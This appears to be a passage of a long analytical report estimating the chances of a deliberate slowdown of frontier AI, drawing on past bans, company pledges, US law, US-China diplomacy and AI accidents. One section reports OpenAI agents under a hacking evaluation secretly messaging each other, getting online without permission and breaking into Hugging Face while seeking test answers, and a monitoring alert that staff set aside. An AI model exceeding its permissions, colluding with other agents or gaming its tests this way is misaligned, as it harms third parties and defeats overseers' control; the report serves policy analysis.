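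Matthijs Maas, who studies law and technology, thinks people usually make the opposite mistake. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), his survey of technological restraint, argues that people remember the weapons states built and mostly forget the ones they abandoned. States considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never carried out. If histories leave out many such cases, restraint is more common than it looks.

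But in Maas's cases, only some states gave up a technology because of its risks. Others did so because of its cost, political infighting or doubts about whether it would work. A government that drops an expensive weapon it doesn't need might still refuse to give up one it needs. Maas also finds that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He considers these conditions weaker or absent for AI.

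The first condition matters a great deal. Another of Heninger's readers noted that a nuclear plant takes six to eight years to build and even longer to pay for itself, while a company can train an AI system and start selling it within a year. One reply was that governments expected AI to add perhaps one percentage point to economic growth, which they might be willing to forgo. That was a fair answer in 2023, but it is less convincing now that AI infrastructure has accounted for most of America's growth in some recent quarters.

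Some parts of AI are easier to copy than others, so how easily people could copy what a halt covers depends on which part that is. Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering by asking whether each posed security risks, had both civilian and military uses, was hard to develop and relied on physical things that governments could control. Only nuclear technology met all four. Encryption posed risks and had both kinds of use, but it was easy to develop and relied on nothing physical that governments could control.

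Frontier AI falls between the two. Training a model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could in principle count, much as they track uranium, but a finished model is a file that anyone can copy. A halt on training new frontier models would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on existing ones, at least until better algorithms make training much cheaper.

### From the cases to a probability

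The event to estimate is a halt on frontier AI development that the leading states agree to and keep for at least ten years. Many of the plans that depend on a slowdown need at least that long. These are the nine main cases so far:

| Case | Length | Agreement between rival states? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | 7 months | No | Kept, then replaced by guidelines |
| Gain-of-function funding pause | 3 years | No | Kept, with exemptions |
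| Nuclear test moratorium | Almost 3 years | Yes | Soviet Union resumed testing |
| 1963 nuclear test ban | 63 years so far | Yes | Mostly kept, but weapons development continued |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 51 years so far | Yes | Soviet Union broke it in secret |
| Human cloning | 29 years so far | No | No known breach |
| Germline editing | 11 years so far | No | At least one breach |
| Outdoor geoengineering | 49 years to 2023 | No | Campaigners blocked two experiments |
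| New US nuclear reactors | 35 years | No | Regulation made them too expensive |

Six of the nine, the two-thirds given at the start of this section, lasted ten years or more, including the two that somebody broke. Adding encryption and the four failures that Heninger's reader listed lowers the share to 6 out of 14, or 43%.

Only three of the nine bans and moratoria were agreements between rival states. Two of those lasted ten years, and only the 1963 test ban did so without a major breach. None of the three stopped its members from developing the weapons it covered. By that measure, the success rate among the cases most like a coordinated AI halt is 0 out of 3. Three cases are too few to show that the true probability is zero, since one success in a fourth case would raise the rate to 25%.

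These shares also start from a stop that somebody had already put in place. Heninger's essay has the same limitation, as one commenter noticed: even if life after an AI ban would be fairly normal, the ban itself could be very unlikely. An estimate therefore has to include the chance that states agree at all. One way to do this is to multiply four factors, each of which assumes that the ones before it went well:

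| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Rival states would at some point ban development of a technology this feared | 20% | 33% |
| AI's commercial and military value doesn't prevent the agreement | 50% | 100% |
| They agree before advanced AI arrives | 25% | 50% |
| They keep the agreement for ten years | 33% | 67% |

The first factor comes from the share of feared technologies whose development rival states have banned. Of five such technologies (nuclear weapons, biological weapons, recombinant DNA, human cloning or editing, and geoengineering), they banned only biological weapons, which gives 20%. Adding chemical weapons, which a 1993 treaty bans, raises the share to two out of six, or 33%. Someone else could reasonably draw up a different list.

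The second factor is a judgement. Biological and chemical weapons were not profitable when states banned them, and many generals doubted they were very useful. The low figure therefore halves the chance. The high figure makes no adjustment, because an AI that threatened everyone would also threaten the country that built it, and governments might come to see this.

The third factor reflects how slow treaties usually are. The first test ban came 18 years after the first atomic bombs, and states banned the development of biological weapons 47 years after banning their use in war. The forecasts for advanced AI in the first section range from about one year to 14 years. But the 1958 test moratorium shows that rivals can stop without waiting for a treaty, so this factor should not be close to zero.

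The last factor depends mostly on verification. Two of the three agreements between rivals lasted ten years (67%), but only one did so without a major breach (33%). The Soviet Union cheated on the treaty that had no inspections. The higher figure is more appropriate if governments can keep track of AI chips, but even the lower one may be too high if secret training is easy.

Multiplying the low figures gives about 0.8%, and multiplying the high ones gives about 11%. The high end should probably be nearer 15%, because the factors are likely to be correlated. Governments frightened enough to give up AI's military value would also be likely to move quickly and accept inspections. For a coordinated halt of only six months, the last factor is close to 100%, since all three agreements between rivals lasted that long, and the range becomes about 2.5% to 17%.

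These numbers are rough but useful for choosing between agendas. In the earlier example, the agent foundations programme needed a slowdown probability of about 22% to be the better choice, even after allowing for a hand-off value of 0.6. A 10% chance of a long coordinated halt is not enough by itself. Either the programme's leverage in a slowdown would have to be about 14 instead of 6, or other causes of a long slowdown would have to raise the total probability to about 22%.

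## How likely governments and companies are to slow AI on purpose

Judging from past bans and moratoria, the chance that the leading states will halt frontier AI for at least ten years is roughly 1% to 11%. That estimate leaves out almost everything governments and AI companies are doing now, and the debate about slowing down has changed a lot since July 2026. Companies alone, or a single government, could also bring about a smaller slowdown.

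### What AI companies have promised

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to overtake it, so companies would significantly delay advanced AI only if most of the leading ones slowed down.

Many people who build frontier models want a deliberate slowdown to be possible. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to back international work on tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

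They didn't promise to slow down or ask anyone else to do so yet. They want the option to slow down because they think competition keeps each company and country from doing it alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, thinks that pacing will work only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse. The statement is good evidence that these people would cooperate with a slowdown that applied to everyone, but much weaker evidence that their companies will start one.

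Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, partly because AI had begun to speed up AI research. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, since researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He believes current models are worth studying, so even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

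Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. They could check whether the company is keeping its promises, including a promise to slow down. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Even the full plan falls well short of a halt, since Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

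According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may protect OpenAI from some pressure to grow, but it doesn't slow research. OpenAI launched a range of more autonomous products the same week.

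US antitrust law makes it harder for companies to slow down together. It generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint promise to train weaker models could look like such an agreement. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

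The Trump administration has so far preferred to let companies regulate themselves. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but sets no limit on training. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. If most politicians agree with Sacks, voluntary promises could make a binding law less likely.

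Anthropic has since taken the first steps that hold back its own work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted the time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the file of numbers someone would need to steal to copy the model. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models.

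Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's closest rival is three months behind, the delay gives up half of Anthropic's lead. But research continues during the delay, and a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project suggests it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh, *AI*, 2026), which shows that investors can tolerate a short delay. They might react very differently to a delay long enough for Anthropic to lose its lead.

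Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind these measures. Anthropic hopes that its safety practices will pressure other companies into copying them, and Amodei admits that this works best if Anthropic is ahead. Mowshowitz replies that staying ahead also pushes the others to build superintelligence faster. On this view, the gain from better practices is too small to make up for the added speed. Anthropic's delay supports Amodei's side, since it shows that the company will sometimes give up part of its lead, but no rival has yet matched the delay.

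### How the odds change with the definition of a pause

Forecasters were estimating the chance of such a pause well before Anthropic's delay. In March 2024, Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many users, opened the question *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024). The answer would be Yes if at least one of the three companies announced before January 1, 2026 that it was "pausing all training runs above a certain size" and gave safety as the reason. In mid-2025, the combined forecast of 85 users was 2.5%, with a range of 1% to 5%.

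*Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a separate market that copies the outcome of the Metaculus question, quotes that question's resolution rules, which add that "the length of the pause does not matter". Traders in that market at one point put the chance of an announcement at 12%. The gap between the market's forecast and Metaculus's is partly a warning that forecasts of rare events can be unreliable. By October 2025 the Metaculus figure had dropped to 0.1%, and the question resolved No because no company announced such a pause before the deadline. An earlier pause question by Metaculus users jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) also resolved No for all three companies.

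Metaculus users gave a 10% chance that three or more frontier AI companies would issue a joint statement before 2026 committing to constrain their AI's capabilities. That is four times the chance they gave to a single company stopping its largest training runs, presumably because companies give up less by making a statement. Metaculus also resolved the joint statement question No.

Anthropic's delay in November 2026 might have counted as a Yes on the training question if it had come a year earlier. Amodei announced it publicly and gave security and alignment as the reasons, and a six-week pause is long enough under the rules. It is less clear that Anthropic paused *all* runs above a certain size, since Amodei described a delay to one model. Someone who needs the probability of "a pause" could therefore reach almost any number by choosing a definition:

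| What counts as a pause | Forecast for before 2026 | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One leading company delays one large training run | None | Anthropic did so in November 2026 |
| One leading company stops all its largest runs, for any length of time | 2.5% | Arguably the same delay |
| Three or more companies jointly promise to constrain capabilities | 10% | No such promise |
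| The leading companies all stop for at least six months | None | Nothing close to this |

The forecasters' estimates may have been right for 2025 and still be of little use for 2027, because they made them before AI had clearly begun to accelerate AI research and before company leaders argued publicly for a slowdown. A pause of some kind has now happened, but the only event that may have met the forecasters' definition would barely help research that needs years. Both the 2.5% estimate and the fact that a pause has happened are therefore nearly useless for valuing such research.

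### What American law can stop

A law about AI can act as a brake only if officials have the power to stop or delay a training run, or a company's internal use of a model, and are willing to use that power. American states have passed the main laws on frontier AI so far, and three of these matter most.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce their models' risks. It also requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects employees who reveal dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at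 the same time. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits, which no state had required before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A company can obey all three laws and still develop AI as fast as it can, because each developer writes its own framework and the states mainly punish missing or false information. A $1 million fine would also be small for a company like OpenAI, which was seeking investment in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In 2024, California came closer to a law that could slow development. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it.

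The state laws could still make a later deliberate slowdown more likely, because incident reports and audits would give officials evidence that a particular model is dangerous. But even basic testing may not become universal soon. Metaculus users gave a 51% chance that at least one frontier model released in 2029 would lack a third-party evaluation of dangerous capabilities. One such model from any country would resolve the question as Yes, so the forecast is weaker evidence about American law than it may appear.

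Amodei has proposed a federal law that would let the government slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlines five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) quotes the important details. The government could block a company from releasing a model, or from training it or using it internally, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, and an agency could extend that wait substantially.

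Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, supports both powers but doubts that the first, blocking new models, would work well. Nobody can yet reliably measure a new model's risk, so each decision to block one would depend on a disputed judgement. He would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap is easier to apply because officials would only have to measure computing power, not judge whether each model was safe. But it is harder to get through Congress because it would restrict companies before anyone had shown that a particular model was dangerous.

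Some members of Congress want a complete stop. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress. This narrower ban is fairly close to Amodei's speed limit, so a compromise on automated AI research looks much more likely to pass than the original bill.

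The main obstacle to the ban is President Trump, who has said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and finds growing support for restrictions. But until January 2029 any bill would need either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers, and many forecasts put advanced AI before then. The ban therefore has perhaps a 1% to 3% chance of becoming law in time.

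Congress could even weaken existing rules through federal preemption, in which a national law stops states from passing or enforcing their own. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and neither wants it to shield companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A weak federal law with broad preemption would make a slowdown less likely than no federal law at all, because it would prevent a large state like California from passing its own law to slow AI development.

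### What a halt by the United States and China would take

Even with Congress's support, a slowdown by the United States alone would let Chinese companies catch up. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Amodei is more hopeful about what companies and domestic law can achieve, though he also wants coordination with China. Much of this disagreement is about how difficult alignment is, since a slowdown of a year or two wouldn't need a treaty but a decade-long one would.

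In November 2025, MIRI published the most detailed proposal for a long halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what experts think OpenAI used for its 2023 model GPT-4. Inspectors would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Members would also have to register any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement easier to evade. People could keep using existing AI systems. MIRI accepts that governments don't yet have the political will for this.

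The AI Futures Project calls its own proposal for an international slowdown Plan A. Lifland would be content with either deal and suggests that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to build superintelligence anyway, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing its lead, and look for ways to slow China down. The pause might therefore last only as long as the talks, and if they failed, it would have done little to help safety research that takes a long time.

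Both countries would want proof that the other was complying. Inspectors could look for the chips that large training runs need, but three things make this difficult:

- Chips don't have to be in the country that uses them. In November, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. Inspectors would have to check who was using a data centre as well as where it was.
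- China is trying to make its own AI chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks it is many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If it catches up, nobody could count Chinese chips from foreign companies' sales records, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.
- Algorithmic progress would probably continue. Suppose it cuts the computing power that a given capability needs by two-thirds each year. After five years, a company could match today's best model with 1/3⁵, or 1/243, of the computing power, which would be far easier to hide.

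The last problem is why MIRI's draft also restricts research. Inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, so they would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Embedded evaluators could help, but each government would have to let people it trusts less than its own citizens into its most sensitive laboratories. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* think the world still lacks the tools for this kind of verification. Governments may therefore be able to verify a two-year halt before they can verify a ten-year one.

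An agreement must also say how development can restart. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between halting AI progress and approving further steps. To halt, the two governments need only agree that the next step is too dangerous for now. To approve a step, they need a shared standard for what is safe enough and someone whose judgement both trust, which is much harder with today's science. If they agree on a halt but never on a standard, the halt could last a long time by default, as the stop in American reactor construction did. Or they might let it lapse once either government grows impatient. Slow research would benefit from a long halt, but a lapse might cut it off just before it was ready.

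So far, the US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk and to take some basic precautions, but not to limit how capable their AI can become. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has made clear how serious an incident must be to be reported through it. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

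Small agreements sometimes come before large ones. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and less than two months later they signed the first nuclear test ban. But they had been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958, while the United States and China aren't known to be negotiating any limit on AI training.

Trump also told the Shenzhen meeting that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) describes a similar contrast in September, when Xi said that AI must develop under human control. China may be sincere, but it also has a reason to want the United States to stop, because it is behind. A halt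 in both countries would preserve the American lead, however, and Xi hasn't publicly offered to stop Chinese companies.

American chip policy makes China less likely to agree to a halt, because it is hard to persuade a rival that stopping is in everyone's interest while trying to keep it behind. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety and also to keep advanced chips out of its hands. After the September essay, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and a state newspaper dismissed the essay as an attempt to hold China back. The chip restrictions still make sense for someone who expects no deal, because they protect the lead that gives the United States time to be careful. They may also give China a reason to negotiate.

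Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but also because AI has benefits and he believes people can build it safely. A verified halt that included China would answer the first objection but not the other two. In December, he began a statement with "If there was a truly global, verifiable pause", which The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) reported as a call for one. If he does now favour such a halt, he and Lifland differ mostly on whether China would agree to it and whether anyone could verify it.

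### Separate estimates for each kind of slowdown

The estimates below are for slowdowns that begin before superintelligence arrives and last at least six months. They are judgements based on the evidence above, and the ranges show where reasonable people might differ.

To slow down together voluntarily, companies would first need some assurance that doing so was legal. There is perhaps a 25% to 40% chance that regulators or courts provide this in time. The chance that the leading companies would then hold back for six months is lower, perhaps 20% to 25%, because the longest delay so far is six weeks, at one company. Multiplying these gives a 5% to 10% chance that both happen.

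The US government has perhaps a 20% to 30% chance of getting the power to stop frontier AI development in time. If it gets that power, the chance that it stops development for six months without a deal with China might be only a quarter to a third, because officials would worry about losing the lead. The overall chance of the United States stopping development alone is therefore also about 5% to 10%.

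Suppose the United States has a 15% to 30% chance of becoming willing to stop if China does, and China then has a 30% to 60% chance of agreeing on terms that both can check. The chance that both countries halt is then 4.5% to 18%. For the halt to last ten years, both must also keep the agreement, and the historical cases suggest a 33% to 67% chance of that. The chance of a ten-year halt is therefore 1.5% to 12%, close to the 0.8% to 11% from past bans. Both methods use the same estimate of whether an agreement would last, so they support each other less than the match suggests.

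| Who slows down | At least six months | At least ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US companies together, by choice | 5–10% | Close to 0% |
| The United States by law, without China | 5–10% | 0–1% |
| The United States and China together | 4.5–18% | 1.5–12% |
| Any of these | 14.5–38% | 1.5–13% |

The rows can be added because they don't overlap. If both countries agree to a halt, it counts only in the third row, even though American companies would also be slowing down under American law. Separate estimates of how likely companies, the US government and the two countries together are to slow down would each include that halt. With the high figures, those estimates would be 38%, 28% and 18%, and adding them would give 84% instead of 38%.

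One kind of slowdown can also make another more or less likely. Voluntary pacing gives lawmakers tested methods, such as embedded evaluators and waiting periods, though it may also convince them that no law is necessary. An American slowdown would probably make a treaty more likely, as Lifland hopes, because China would have less reason to suspect a trick. A treaty would in turn remove the most common argument against national laws, that China would win.

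American willingness to stop therefore matters most. On these estimates, the chance of a joint six-month halt is 4.5% to 18% today, but it would rise to 30% to 60% if the United States became willing. Someone deciding whether to start a long research programme should watch for that change more than for another statement from AI companies. Even then, the chance of a ten-year halt would be only 10% to 40%, and the agent foundations programme in the earlier example needed a chance of about 22%.

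All these ranges already include slowdowns adopted after an AI accident, which is one of the main things that might change Americans' minds.

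## Slowdowns that follow an AI accident, and the research that is useful then

Many people who want AI to slow down expect help from a warning shot, an AI accident that alarms people without being a catastrophe. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, calls this expectation a fantasy of "easy, free support". An accident can lead to a slowdown, but only if several things happen after it. Research can make some of them more likely, but mostly if it is done before the accident.

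### From an accident to a slowdown

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions for an event to bring about an effective response. It has to be likely and to come early enough. It also has to be visceral, sudden and unexpected, people have to blame AI for it, and their reaction has to be hostility to further AI development. Finally, a suitable policy has to be available. These conditions fit into five steps:

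1. A serious accident happens while there is still time to slow down.
2. People notice it.
3. They attribute it to AI.
4. They take it as a sign that further AI development will bring something worse.
5. A policy that would slow AI is ready, and those in charge adopt it.

The chance of a slowdown by this route is the product of the five probabilities, as in the earlier estimate for a coordinated halt. The table uses invented numbers for a moderate accident, such as AI agents breaking into a company's computers, and for a disaster, such as a pandemic that somebody caused with AI's help. A slowdown counts only if it lasts at least six months.

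| Step | Moderate accident | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| It happens in time | 80% | 15% |
| People notice it | 90% | 100% |
| They attribute it to AI | 80% | 60% |
| They expect worse to follow | 50% | 80% |
| A slowdown policy is ready and adopted | 20% | 50% |
| All five | 5.8% | 3.6% |

The product cannot be larger than its smallest factor. Even if the first four steps were certain for the moderate accident, the chance of a slowdown would be only 20%. Making the accident itself certain would raise the total from 5.8% to 7.2%, while doubling the last factor would raise it to 11.5%. Someone who wants a slowdown should therefore focus more on what governments will do after an accident than on whether one will happen.

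The disaster is more persuasive but contributes less, because it is less likely to come in time. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that an AI capable of that much damage would probably already be able to copy and maintain itself outside human control, so the warning might come too late. A severe pandemic could also keep governments busy for years while AI companies carried on almost as before.

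These figures are part of the previous section's estimates, not an addition to them.

### Where the chain broke in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota. When *Warning shots for AI existential risk* discussed the attack, nobody had confirmed whether AI was involved, so the steps that lead from an incident to a slowdown had stopped at attribution.

Attribution was much easier in 2025, when Anthropic discovered a hacking campaign in which its coding agent, Claude Code, did most of the work by itself. Anthropic partly disrupted the campaign and predicted more like it. But it argued that the abilities that help attackers also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense", which is a reason to keep building such models. In this case the chain reached the fourth step, but the resulting policy was to build more AI.

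The most serious test so far involved OpenAI's models. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well some of them could hack with their safeguards reduced. The AI agents had no permission to use the internet, and most were supposed to work separately. They found ways to exchange messages and get online, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to their tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), nobody had told them to do this.

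OpenAI staff almost failed to notice their agents' role in a break-in at Hugging Face. One team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on June 27, and staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day, about eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs.

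OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that AI safety would be solved "with broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). His company had a reason to think so. Its security team tried to use an AI lab's model against the intruder, found that the model's safety restrictions got in the way, and switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Someone could reasonably conclude that defenders need fewer restrictions on AI, which is close to the opposite of a slowdown.

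The incident led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on August 26. In September, OpenAI paused training again after finding that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. By then, the leaders of several AI companies seemed ready to slow down. *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down after recent safety* (Ruwitch and Martínez, 2026) connected this to the incidents and a prominent resignation.

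Trump agreed with Xi to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Three days after that report, the leading companies signed the voluntary White House accord. Whether or not the incidents prompted the accord, it fits a warning in *Warning shots for AI existential risk* that governments often respond to a crisis with whatever policy is ready and looks easy.

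These accidents led to company pauses that lasted weeks, but to no government action that slowed AI. This makes 20% look too high for the last step while Trump is president. Halving it to 10% would lower the total for a moderate accident to 2.9%.

### Did the incidents change public opinion?

Most Americans wanted AI to slow down before any of this happened. In the summer of 2025, 67% favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform people at most tasks, and 16% opposed it, according to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. That October, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, according to *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause.

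By May 2026, over 70% of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) put the figure at 64% in late September, about two months after the Hugging Face incident became public. The two polls used different questions and samples, so the lower figure doesn't mean that this view became less common, but there is no sign of a surge after the incident.

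Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* measures change better because it compares two dates. The share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. There was also news about jobs, electricity prices and much else in that period, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from accidents.

Most people already favour slowing AI, so an accident can't add much support. It could still make them care more, or make politicians act. Republicans' views matter most while their party holds the presidency, and they are less worried than Democrats. In September, 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 53% of Democrats, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans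 want to slow AI development but not stop it, which favours a limit on its speed over a treaty that halts frontier training.

People who already doubt the danger may be especially hard to persuade. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study that asked sceptics how they would react to a series of AI accidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They said they would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25%. They may have assumed that governments would respond strongly, in which case they are less stubborn than the low number suggests. They were also predicting their own reactions, and people who live through a disaster may react differently.

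### Why accidents might not help

The worst accidents may be the hardest to blame on AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and finding out whether somebody had used AI to design a virus would be even harder, because the virus might show no trace of AI use. An AI company could search its records, but it may not have kept the relevant conversations, and a careful attacker would use a model that nobody monitors. People may also blame something other than AI development. If police robots hurt demonstrators, for instance, the public might be angry at the police and the robots' manufacturer.

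People may also get used to accidents. Drones dropped tear gas on crowds in 2018 and 2024, which caused local outrage but no lasting response. There are now enough AI incidents for this to happen. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays a report that companies have found at least tens of thousands, most of which aren't known to have done any harm. If most incidents are harmless, people may learn to ignore all of them. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that a degraded information environment makes it harder for any warning to get through.

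On the other hand, more accidents give a government more chances to act. Suppose each serious accident has a 5% chance of leading to a slowdown. If the chances were independent, the chance of a slowdown after five accidents would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. But they aren't independent, because the same people decide each time. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that the government is open to a slowdown at all, and that an open government acts on each accident with a probability of 25%. One accident still has a 5% chance of leading to a slowdown, but the chance after five is now 20% × (1 − 0.75⁵), or about 15%, and no number of accidents can raise it above 20%. An election that brings in a more open government could therefore raise the chance of a slowdown more than another ten accidents would.

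Even people who take an accident seriously may choose a narrow fix, such as closing the security hole the AI used. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that the response could be minimal, unserious or even harmful, and compares it with the response to COVID-19. But the public sometimes draws a broader lesson than experts do. AI Impacts notes that much of the public saw Chernobyl as a reason to abolish nuclear power, not just to design reactors more carefully.

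Armed forces may see an alarming demonstration as a reason to want more AI. The US military's Maven system used AI to find targets ten times faster, and adding language models made this another five times faster. If a rival demonstrated a similar system, a general would probably ask for a better one.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this argument with a model of two competitors racing to build AI that can do everything people can. A disaster would harm both of them, whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when a competitor compares winning with losing. A warning shot that makes disaster look worse therefore doesn't change that comparison.

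An accident can even speed up the race if each competitor thinks its own AI is safer. Suppose a country believes that its AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and that its rival's has a 20% chance. Winning would lower the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. If an accident convinces the country that a disaster would be ten times as bad, this reason to win becomes ten times as strong.

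The model assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, and its conclusion changes if an accident leads to new rules. Liability would help because it falls on whoever causes the disaster, so it doesn't cancel out between competitors. A halt that both sides could verify should also help, because it would end the race. The last step of the chain therefore matters even more.

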